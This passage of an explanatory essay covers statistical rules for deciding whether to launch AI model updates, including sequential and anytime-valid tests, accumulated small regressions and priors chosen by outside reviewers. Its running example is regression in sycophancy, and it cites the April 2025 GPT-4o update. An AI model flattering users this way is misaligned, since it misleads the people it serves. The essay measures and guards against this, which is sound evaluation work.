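Stopping early more than tripled the false-positive rate, but the share of false claims stayed within its limit. The rule also found more real effects, and with early stopping the average test needed only about 55 observations. Deng and colleagues recommend controlling the share of false claims when a company runs many tests and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. When a single false positive could do great harm, as in a clinical trial, they prefer to control the false-positive rate. By that standard, a developer could monitor sycophancy continuously but should be more careful with dangerous medical advice.

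The proof requires the prior to match the real distribution of effects. The next table shows what happens in the sycophancy example when the prior does not match. The developer uses the normal prior with a mean of 0 and launches the first time the excess probability is 5% or less.

| | One look at 1,000 prompts | Up to five looks, at 1,000 to 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with a true regression of exactly 2 points that launch | 45% | 59% |
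| Share of launches beyond the tolerance if regressions average 0, as the prior assumes | 0.9% | 1% |
| Share of launches beyond the tolerance if regressions really average 2 points | 27% | 26% |
| Launches beyond the tolerance per 100 updates in that case | 12 | 15 |

Extra looks do very little harm if the prior is right. If it is wrong, they lead to more launches, with good and bad candidates in about the same proportion as before. The number of bad launches therefore rises by about a fifth, though their share of all launches hardly changes.

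Some kinds of repeated testing are wrong under any prior. Deng and colleagues warn against collecting all the data and then reporting the results as of the most favorable moment, because choosing that moment uses data from after the supposed stopping point. They also warn against "testing until win", where a team modifies a feature, retests it and counts only the latest test. A developer who slightly retrains a rejected candidate and counts only the new evaluation is doing the same thing. The earlier failures are also evidence about the new candidate, although Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide how much weight to give them when the versions differ.

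A valid stopping rule can also end a test too soon if the early data are unrepresentative. Companies often run website tests for whole weeks because weekend users behave differently from weekday users. The equivalent precaution in a model evaluation is to shuffle the prompts so that the first thousand are not all about one subject.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Statisticians have also developed *anytime-valid* tests, which allow continuous monitoring without a prior. They limit the probability of ever making a false claim, however often the developer checks the data. This limit holds whatever the true size of the regression, not just on average over a prior. However, the intervals have to be wider than those of a test that checks the data only once. Two recent methods recover much of the lost precision by carefully choosing which responses people label.

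*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes DISCERN, a method for judging model updates. An input on which both versions give the same answer cannot contribute to a regression. If the versions disagree on fewer inputs than the tolerance allows, the regression must therefore be within the tolerance, and the developer needs no labels to establish this. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. It then returns "safe", meaning that the regression is below the tolerance, or "regression", meaning that it is above zero. The probability that it ever returns a false verdict is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

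Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of conventional classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main experiment, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point, DISCERN caught 651 of 660 regressions of 2 points or more within 5,000 inputs and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels. The 163 audits with disagreement above 1% needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labeled every input.

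The two verdicts overlap. If the true regression is 1.5 points and the tolerance is 2, both "safe" and "regression" are true, and DISCERN may return either. A developer who blocked every candidate with a "regression" verdict would therefore sometimes block one whose regression is within the tolerance. The developer can avoid this by waiting for a "safe" verdict or for evidence that the regression exceeds the tolerance.

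DISCERN also requires answers that a computer can compare, such as multiple-choice options. Balachandran excludes open-ended responses graded by a judge, which most developers would use to measure sycophancy. Two chat responses almost never match word for word, and comparing their meaning is not much more reliable. Usama and Qadir (2026) found in *Where Did the Update Go?* that processing prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's chat responses. With that much variation from batching alone, an update could not meet any realistic tolerance without labels.

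*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, which can handle free text because it uses a language model as a judge. For each prompt, the judge estimates the probabilities that only the new version is right, that only the old one is, and that there is no difference. SOLD uses these estimates to predict the overall change in accuracy and to choose which prompts people should label. It then uses the labels to correct the judge's errors.

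SOLD runs four tests, each of which makes a series of bets against a hypothesis, such as "accuracy fell by at least the tolerance". Each test starts with a wealth of 1. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth does not grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become large. SOLD rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 2 divided by the permitted error rate, which is 40 at a 5% rate. It reports that the update improved accuracy by more than the tolerance, worsened it by more than the tolerance, or made a negligible difference. At this rate, the probability of a wrong report is at most 5% no matter when labeling stops, even if the judge is poor.

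Labeling only the prompts about which the judge is unsure can slow the growth of evidence. Suppose the judge is 99% confident that only the new version is right on a prompt, and SOLD therefore rarely labels it. Rarely chosen labels get a large weight, so a label that contradicted the judge would count heavily. Every bet would have to stay small enough to survive such a label, and the evidence would grow slowly even if none ever appeared. SOLD therefore gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection that grows with how badly the judge's prediction could turn out.

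Zhou and colleagues compared the number of labels that several methods needed, relative to SOLD:

| Data | Random labeling without a judge | DISCERN | Labeling where the judge is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 2.45 times | 2.88 times | 6.49 times |
| EVOUNA (answers to factual questions) | 2.39 times | 2.59 times | 2.75 times |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) | 5.41 times | 6.65 times | 9.47 times |

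No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs on the two real datasets. But the savings depend on the judge. When the simulated judge was severely overconfident, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels unless it recalibrated the judge along the way. The comparison may also be unfair to DISCERN, because Zhou and colleagues had it label every disagreement it drew. In Balachandran's own experiments, that version needed about twice as many labels as one that sampled the disagreements.

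SOLD distinguishes improvements from negligible differences, but a launch decision doesn't require that distinction. The developer can launch as soon as SOLD rejects the hypothesis that the candidate is worse by the tolerance or more. Used this way, SOLD is a non-inferiority test that permits continuous monitoring. Like DISCERN, it doesn't use the record of past updates.

### When small regressions add up

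Suppose a developer launches five updates in a row, each with the same posterior as the original candidate, which had a mean of 0.58 points, a standard deviation of 0.78 points and an excess probability of 3.5%. Each passes at a 5% cut-off. The means add and, if the posteriors are independent, so do the variances. The total regression then has a mean of 5 × 0.578 = 2.89 points and a standard deviation of √5 × 0.784 = 1.75 points. The probability that it exceeds 2 points is 69%.

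| Updates launched | Mean total regression | Probability that the total exceeds 2 points | Probability that it exceeds 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.5% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 42% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 58% | 14% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 69% | 26% |

Even 69% is probably too low, because the normal prior assumes that updates have no effect on average, and five consecutive observed regressions of 1.5 points are evidence against that. With flat priors, the mean total regression would be 7.5 points, and the probability that the total exceeds 2 points would be 97%.

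Such a run of bad results is unusual if the prior is right. True regressions would then average zero, and launched candidates would on average be slightly better than the versions they replaced, because the rule holds back some of the worst. The total regression after five launches would exceed 2 points only about 10% of the time, though that is far more than the 0.9% for a single launch, and the developer could not detect it from any one test.

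Medical researchers call this problem *biocreep*. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about coronary stents and implantable valves, because researchers may test each generation only against the previous one and allow some loss of effectiveness each time. According to Gladstone and Vach, fears of biocreep in the US Congress prompted a government study of how the FDA used non-inferiority trials. But biocreep is not inevitable, because losses and gains should roughly cancel out if new treatments are as good as old ones on average, as the reviews that Gladstone and Vach cite suggest.

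Anything that makes two treatments look more alike speeds up the process. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An inaccurate judge has a similar effect on model evaluations. The judge described earlier, which measured a true regression of 2 points as 1.5, would understate the total regression over five such updates by 2.5 points.

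Tighter control of errors does not stop small regressions from accumulating. Balachandran proposes sharing a single error budget among all future updates, with the nth update getting a share proportional to 1/n². With a 5% budget, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the fifth 0.1%. This keeps the probability of any false "safe" verdict below 5% over the life of the system, and each audit becomes only slightly more expensive. Balachandran says this rules out biocreep "in the family-wise sense". But a "safe" verdict is correct for any regression below the tolerance, so ten updates could each add 1.9 points, 19 in total, and all ten verdicts would be correct.

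#### A fixed reference version

The most direct remedy is to compare every candidate with the same old version. Medical researchers recommend the equivalent for drug trials. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes using one high-quality comparator across a network of trials. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs for preventing migraine, suggests setting margins partly by how well the original comparator performed against a placebo.

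Using a fixed reference also gives a more precise estimate of the total regression. If the developer uses fresh samples for both versions in each of the five comparisons, the sum of the observed regressions has a standard error of 2.8 points. Comparing the fifth update directly with the original gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, with only 1,000 prompts per version. If the true total were 2.9 points, the fifth update would pass a non-inferiority test against the original, with a 2-point tolerance, about 1% of the time.

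This approach doesn't protect improvements. If earlier updates had reduced sycophancy to 5 points below the reference, a new one could add 5 points and look no worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) considers both comparisons for medical software. One policy approves any update that is acceptable relative to the first approved model, and the other compares each update with the current one. The second encourages improvement over time, but neither limits the errors that build up over repeated tests. In the paper's simulations, biocreep regularly occurred under policies without error guarantees, while two policies that limited bad approvals over the whole sequence controlled it and still approved most beneficial updates.

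Feng and colleagues also require an update to be better on at least one measure and not much worse on the others. This prevents a company from accumulating losses through changes that bring no benefit. An AI developer can add this requirement and compare each candidate with both the incumbent and a fixed reference. The developer then has to keep the reference version available and regrade its responses whenever the prompts or the judge change. It should not replace the reference with a newer version just because the old one has become hard to match.

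#### A cumulative tolerance

Alternatively, the developer can limit the total increase in sycophancy across updates. With a cumulative tolerance of 4 points and a 5% cut-off, the developer in the example could launch three updates but not the fourth, which would bring the probability of exceeding the limit to 14%. An update that reduced sycophancy would leave more of the tolerance for later ones. With a cumulative tolerance of 2 points, the developer could launch only the first update.

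The developer can calculate the total by adding the separate posteriors or, preferably, by comparing the latest update with the fixed reference. Adding the posteriors requires no extra testing, but it carries any error in the prior into every step. If the prior mean is half a point too low, the estimated total after five updates will be about 1.5 points too low, because the prior has 61% of the weight in each estimate.

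A cumulative tolerance can also lead to poor choices, because it favors whichever updates come first. Three minor updates could use up the allowance before a fourth that fixes a serious security flaw. The developer could reserve part of the allowance for such cases, but would have to judge what future updates will be worth to decide how much.

#### A loss function for the whole sequence

A loss function for the whole sequence of updates makes that judgment explicit. The developer calculates the harm from the model's total regression for as long as it lasts and subtracts the accumulated benefits, rather than assessing each update's regression separately.

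How long regressions last can make a large difference to the total. Suppose the five updates launch a month apart and each adds 0.58 points that no later update removes. If the developer counts each regression only in the month of its launch, the total is 2.9 point-months. But by the end of the fifth month, the first regression has lasted five months, the second four, and so on, so the total is 0.58 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 8.7 point-months, three times as much. The benefits last too, and the developer should count them in the same way.

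If harm is proportional to the number of sycophantic responses, accumulation is not a separate problem. If each update's benefits outweigh 2 points of sycophancy, five updates that add 2.9 points in total are well worth launching. Accumulation does matter if harm grows faster than the regression. For example, if harm grows with the square of the total regression, the fifth update adds nine times as much harm as the first, ignoring uncertainty, even though the two look identical when the developer compares each with its own incumbent.

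This approach is the most complete, but the developer must forecast how long regressions will last and what later updates will bring. A fixed reference only requires keeping an old model, so it is the better starting point. The developer can then add a cumulative tolerance for any behavior where it has promised users a limit.

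## Setting error guarantees and testing the rule before use

Before relying on a Bayesian launch rule, a developer needs to know how often it will lead to wrong decisions, including when the prior is wrong. The most developed official advice on this is the draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released on 12 January 2026. It was apparently still a draft in October 2026, when *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"* (Friede and Röver, 2026) cited it as one. The guidance does not cover AI, and it would not be legally binding even if finalized.

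### Three ways to set the criterion

Under the FDA draft, a trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some threshold is high enough. For a model update, the equivalent is an excess probability below the cut-off. The draft describes three ways to choose the required probability:

- *Calibration to a false-positive rate.* The company running the trial sets the criterion so that a drug with no benefit would pass at most 2.5% of the time. The FDA suggests this for trials with complex adaptive designs and for priors that contain no outside information.
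- *Direct reading of the posterior.* If the prior accurately summarizes the existing evidence, a 98% probability that the drug works leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't. The company and the FDA then judge whether 2% is small enough. The draft considers this suitable for analyses that use outside data.
- *Minimizing expected loss.* The criterion reflects the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. It can also take account of side effects, the seriousness of the disease and the other treatments available.

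A launch rule with a 5% cut-off and a prior from past updates relies on a direct reading of the posterior probability, while one with harm weights minimizes expected loss. Berry Consultants' *Guide to the draft FDA Bayesian guidance 2026* reports that most Bayesian trials at the FDA have so far used calibration. The draft guidance leaves companies unsure when they must calibrate. The cancer research association AACR (2026) asked the FDA to clarify this, as did the biotechnology trade group BIO, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*.

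### What calibration costs

In the sycophancy example, the normal prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. With a 5% cut-off, the Bayesian rule launches 45% of candidates whose true regression equals the 2-point tolerance. A developer who wants to reduce this false-acceptance rate to 5% can find the necessary cut-off in three steps:

1. Find the largest observed regression that the rule may accept: 2 − 1.645 × 1.263 = −0.08 points.
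2. Find the posterior for a candidate with that result. Its mean is 0.385 × (−0.08) = −0.03 points and its standard deviation is 0.784.
3. Calculate the excess probability: 1 − Φ((2 + 0.03) / 0.784) = 0.5%.

The cut-off therefore falls from 5% to about 0.5%. But −0.08 points is also the boundary of the non-inferiority test, so the two rules now launch exactly the same candidates. The record of past updates no longer affects the decision. A stronger prior just requires a lower cut-off to cancel it out:

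| Standard deviation of the prior | Cut-off that gives 5% false acceptance | Largest observed regression accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.0008% | −0.08 points |
| 1 point | 0.5% | −0.08 points |
| 3 points | 3.8% | −0.08 points |

If the normal prior is right, a 0.5% cut-off makes sense only when a bad launch is about 200 times as harmful as a needless hold. The developer could instead collect more data. Matching the uncalibrated rule's 87% launch rate while keeping false acceptance at 5% would require about 7,800 prompts per version instead of 1,000. At the earlier price of $5 per graded response, the extra prompts would cost $68,000.

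Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) prove in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that this result is general. Many common comparisons have a *uniformly most powerful test*, which approves effective treatments at least as often as any other test with the same false-positive rate. Past data are fixed when a new trial begins, so a rule that uses them is still a rule about which new results to accept. It therefore can't outperform the most powerful test at the same false-positive rate, even if it gives less weight to past data that conflict with the new results.

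Kopp-Schneider and colleagues give the example of a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children, where a response rate of 20% would be uninteresting. The standard test requires at least 13 responses, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Suppose 12 of 40 adults responded in an earlier trial. If the adult data count at half weight, 12 responses among the children give a 95% posterior probability that their response rate exceeds 20%. If that is enough to pass, a drug with a true response rate of 30% would pass 56% of the time instead of 42%, but a drug with a 20% rate would pass 8.8% of the time instead of 4.3%. Raising the required probability to 97% lowers the false-positive rate to 4.3% again, but the drug then needs 13 responses to pass, as in the standard test. They found the same when they combined the two sets of data in several other ways.

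They conclude that researchers who want to use past data must give up strict control of the false-positive rate. Trials that test several groups together may be an exception. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) examines trials of one drug in several diseases and finds that sharing information between groups can sometimes increase power even under strict control. A developer who pools data across behaviors might therefore gain power too, but the paper warns that most methods of sharing information do not control the false-positive rate.

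A non-inferiority test with a 45% error rate would launch the same candidates as the Bayesian rule with a 5% cut-off. Because of such equivalences, *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023) recommends comparing a rule that uses past data with an ordinary test at the same false-positive rate. By that comparison, the Bayesian rule in the example has no advantage in power. The prior does give a reason to accept a 45% error rate at the tolerance, since it implies that few updates are that bad.

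### Limiting the error rate without calibrating fully

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian rule should have to meet error limits. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, cites Frank Harrell, who, like Arjas and Gasbarra, objects to combining the two approaches. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), describes as discouraging the fact that calibration came first in the FDA's draft guidance.

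Friede and Röver go further and call false-positive rates at single fixed values "a distraction" in many Bayesian analyses. They argue that a prior already describes how likely each true value is, so testing the rule at a value that is very unlikely under the prior amounts to assuming that the model is wrong. If researchers suspect that the model is wrong, they should change it, for example by using a robust or fat-tailed prior, rather than change the decision threshold.

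In the sycophancy example, the robust prior with 20% of its weight on a vague component lowers the false-acceptance rate at the tolerance from 45% to 29%. Unlike a lower cut-off, it also makes the rule respond better to large observed regressions. But the developer may not have anticipated the actual fault in the model.

Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, compromise by converting the Bayesian rule into an ordinary test and capping the error rate that this test would need. With a cap of 15%, the rule in the example would accept observed regressions up to 0.7 points. If the prior is right, it would launch 67% of updates, compared with 87% without the cap and 48% under the 5% non-inferiority test. If updates really worsen sycophancy by 2 points on average, 15% of the updates it launches would exceed the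 tolerance, compared with 27% without the cap.

A cap is especially useful when the past data describe only one of the two versions. Calderazzo and colleagues study trials that add old control patients to the new control group, where the false-positive rate can approach 100%. The same problem could arise if a developer adds old results for the incumbent to new ones. Suppose the incumbent gave 800 sycophantic responses on 10,000 old prompts, a rate of 8%, but the new prompts are easier and its true rate on them is 5%. The candidate's true rate on the new prompts is 7%, a regression of 2 points. If the developer tests both versions on 1,000 new prompts and adds the old incumbent results, the incumbent's estimated rate will be about 7.7%, and the candidate will look better. With a 5% cut-off, the rule would launch this candidate about 95% of the time.

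The conflict would be easy to detect because the incumbent's old and new rates would typically differ by about four standard errors. One version of Calderazzo and colleagues' method gives old data less weight as this gap grows, and none beyond a preset limit. Friede and Röver would instead give the old and new incumbent rates separate parameters. Either approach would prevent the error, but the simplest precaution is to run both versions on the same new prompts and use no old incumbent results.

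Calibrating the rule to hold the false-acceptance rate to 5% is still reasonable for severe harms, or when the developer has no trustworthy record of past updates. Otherwise, the developer can just report the rate, so that reviewers can see how much protection the rule gives if the prior is wrong.

### Simulating the rule before use

The developer can test a rule by simulating many updates and counting its mistakes. A *design prior* generates the true regressions, as in the earlier check on a wrong prior, while the rule decides using its own prior, which the FDA draft calls the *analysis prior*. The draft recommends trying several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones.

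For a launch rule, each simulated update takes four steps:

1. Draw a true regression from the design prior.
2. Generate evaluation results for both versions, using the planned number of prompts.
3. Apply the launch rule with the analysis prior.
4. Record a bad launch if the rule launches a candidate whose true regression exceeds the tolerance, or a needless hold if it holds back one whose regression does not.

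With 10,000 simulated updates, an estimated bad-launch share of about 1% has a simulation error of about 0.1 percentage points. When all the distributions are normal or mixtures of normals, the developer can also calculate the results directly. The next table shows results calculated this way at a 5% cut-off for the normal analysis prior with a standard deviation of 1 point and for the robust analysis prior.

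| Design prior (true regressions) | Bad launches, normal prior | Needless holds, normal prior | Bad launches, robust prior | Needless holds, robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 8 | 111 | 5 | 192 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 37 | 70 | 21 | 113 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 49 | 190 | 29 | 296 |
| Fat-tailed mixture | 4 | 86 | 2 | 164 |

With the normal analysis prior, increasing the standard deviation of true regressions from 1 point to 3 raises the share of launched updates that exceed the tolerance from 0.9% to about 5%. A worse average has a larger effect, raising the share to 7% if updates worsen sycophancy by 1 point on average.

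The developer can use the loss function to choose between the analysis priors. At the 19-to-1 ratio of losses that a 5% cut-off implies, the robust prior increases the total loss by 8% if the normal prior is exactly right and by 29% if true regressions follow the fat-tailed mixture. It reduces the loss by 35% if the true standard deviation is 3 points and by 25% if the true mean is 1 point. The robust prior therefore protects against a bad record or a new training method, and it is worth using unless the developer is confident that neither problem applies.

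The normal prior looks surprisingly good in the fat-tailed simulation because most updates in that mixture barely change the model, and because the simulation counts every bad launch equally. A developer with a convex loss should also record the size of each bad launch. The simulation should include everything else the developer plans to do, such as testing several behaviors, checking the results early or retesting a modified candidate. The FDA draft also recommends comparing a complex design with simpler ones. For a launch rule, the obvious comparison is with the non-inferiority test, applied to the same simulated updates.

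### Finding the tipping point

The simulation shows how the rule behaves in general. A *tipping-point analysis* tests a single decision by changing one assumption until the decision changes. *Testing for treatment effect twice using internal and external controls* applies this method to trials that use outside control data. It calculates how large an unmeasured bias would have to be to overturn the trial's conclusion, and treats the conclusion as fragile if a bias that large is plausible.

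With the normal prior, the candidate in the example has an excess probability of 3.5%, so it passes at a 5% cut-off. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, on its own, for the candidate to fail.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prior | 1 point | 1.1 points |
| Mean of the prior | 0 | 0.22 points |
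| Weight on a vague component with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0 | 11% |
| Grading bias in the candidate's favor | 0 | 0.35 points |
| Tolerance | 2 points | 1.86 points |

All of these changes are plausible. Five past updates cannot distinguish a standard deviation of 1.0 from one of 1.1, and the imperfect judge described earlier understated the regression by half a point. Smaller changes, such as a standard deviation of 1.05 points and a mean of 0.15, would together be enough to reverse the decision to launch this candidate, so the decision is fragile. By contrast, a candidate that tied the incumbent at 80 sycophantic responses would pass with any standard deviation, as long as the prior mean was zero.

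The FDA draft gives another reason to distrust the normal prior here. It says that if the adult results alone would satisfy the criterion for approving a drug in children, a trial in children could hardly change the outcome, so the company should give the adult results less weight. The normal prior has the same problem, because it already puts the excess probability at 2.3% before any testing. The developer would need a standard deviation of about 1.22 points to raise that figure to 5%. The candidate's excess probability after testing would then be 7.2%, and the developer would hold it back.

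### What to fix and record in advance

A developer who can adjust the prior or the choice of past updates after seeing the results can usually find a version that approves the candidate. In the example, the worst of the five past updates had an observed regression of 2.6 points. If the developer excluded it as "not comparable", the other four would vary slightly less than sampling error alone would predict, so the estimated standard deviation would fall from 1 point to zero. Every future candidate would then pass, whatever its results.

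The FDA draft therefore asks companies to set criteria for including past studies before searching for them, and to describe every source they excluded and explain why. FDA statistician James Travis adds in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that companies should not leave out evidence that casts doubt on the drug. The draft also suggests that choosing the method for using past trials before seeing their results can help. An AI developer usually knows its own past results already, but it could ask someone who doesn't know them to use only descriptions of the training changes to decide which updates are comparable.

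Before evaluating a candidate, the developer should record:

- the incumbent, the behaviors, the prompts, the grading method and the checks on the grader
- the tolerance, cut-off and harm weight for each behavior
- the prior, all the past updates considered for it, and the reason for each exclusion
- the number of prompts, the times at which the developer will check the results, and the rule for each check
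- the simulation results, the alternative priors for the sensitivity analysis, and the code and random seeds
- the conditions for retesting a rejected candidate, including how much weight the earlier failure will carry

After the evaluation, the developer should report the results under all the listed priors and explain any departures from the plan. The FDA draft also calls for a measure of the prior's influence, such as the number of patients the prior is equivalent to. In the example, a reviewer would see from this measure that the prior contributes more information than the evaluation.

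According to RAPS, BIO asked the FDA not to demand more documentation for Bayesian trials than for conventional ones. This is hard to accept when the prior can decide the result, because a reviewer can't assess the decision without knowing how the company chose the prior. But conventional tests deserve scrutiny too because, as Ji points out, researchers also use past data to plan them.

### Who should choose the numbers

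Even when the numbers are fixed in advance, a developer that profits from launching could bias them by running the simulations first and registering the prior that leads to the most approvals. In drug trials, the company proposes the prior and the FDA reviews it. The company also needs the FDA's agreement if it doesn't want to calibrate the trial to a false-positive rate.

An AI developer could divide the work by the kind of judgment involved. The prior is mainly a factual question, so a statistician from outside the launch team could set it, with access to the full record, including abandoned candidates. Harm weights are partly moral judgments, so people who would suffer the harms should have a say in them, along with experts who know how often bad responses lead to injury. The developer can estimate the loss from a needless hold, but an outsider should check the estimate because exaggerating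 it would justify a looser cut-off. Once the losses are settled, they determine the cut-off for a simple launch-or-hold decision, so nobody needs to negotiate it separately.

Outsiders have biases too. A reviewer who gets blamed for bad launches but gets no credit for good ones may be too cautious, and a reviewer the developer pays and can replace may be too lenient. The developer can reduce both problems by appointing reviewers for a fixed term and later comparing their priors with what happened. If the reviewers expected 2% of updates to exceed the tolerance and 10% did, the next prior should change. Publishing the tipping points would also help outsiders see which disagreements matter to the decision.

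### Behaviors that nobody measured

None of this protects users from a regression in a behavior that the developer didn't test, such as sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The developer could set a prior for an untested behavior, but without data the posterior would equal the prior. With the normal prior alone, the behavior would pass at a 5% cut-off. The rule should therefore treat an untested behavior as unknown, even if its record is good.

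Pooling doesn't solve the problem either, because a hierarchical model can predict the regression in a new behavior from the regressions in others only if the new behavior is exchangeable with them. Developers tend to measure the behaviors they worry about and train against. The behaviors they have overlooked may change more, and developers can't include those in the model until they think of them.

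This is why expert testers should be able to delay a launch even when every measured behavior passes. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that the evaluations miss. The testers raise a concern about 60% of these updates and about 10% of the others. When they do raise a concern, the probability of a serious fault is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 24%.

About three in four concerns would be false alarms, but a 24% chance that a concern is real is still well above the 5% cut-off. If the testers raise no concern, the risk of a real problem falls only to 2.3%, so their silence is weaker evidence than it may seem.

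A veto should pause the launch while the developer investigates. The testers should describe what seems wrong and give examples, which the developer can use to write an evaluation for the new behavior. The developer can then run that evaluation on both versions and apply a tolerance and cut-off as usual. If nobody can find a way to measure the concern, a named person outside the launch team should decide whether to continue and record the reasons. Testers should not also have the power to approve a candidate that failed its evaluation, because they would come under pressure to use it.

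The developer should also keep a record of every concern and what came of it, including concerns about models it launched anyway. Over time, this record would let the developer replace the invented 60% and 10% with real rates. It might also show that some testers are much better than others at noticing faults the evaluations miss.
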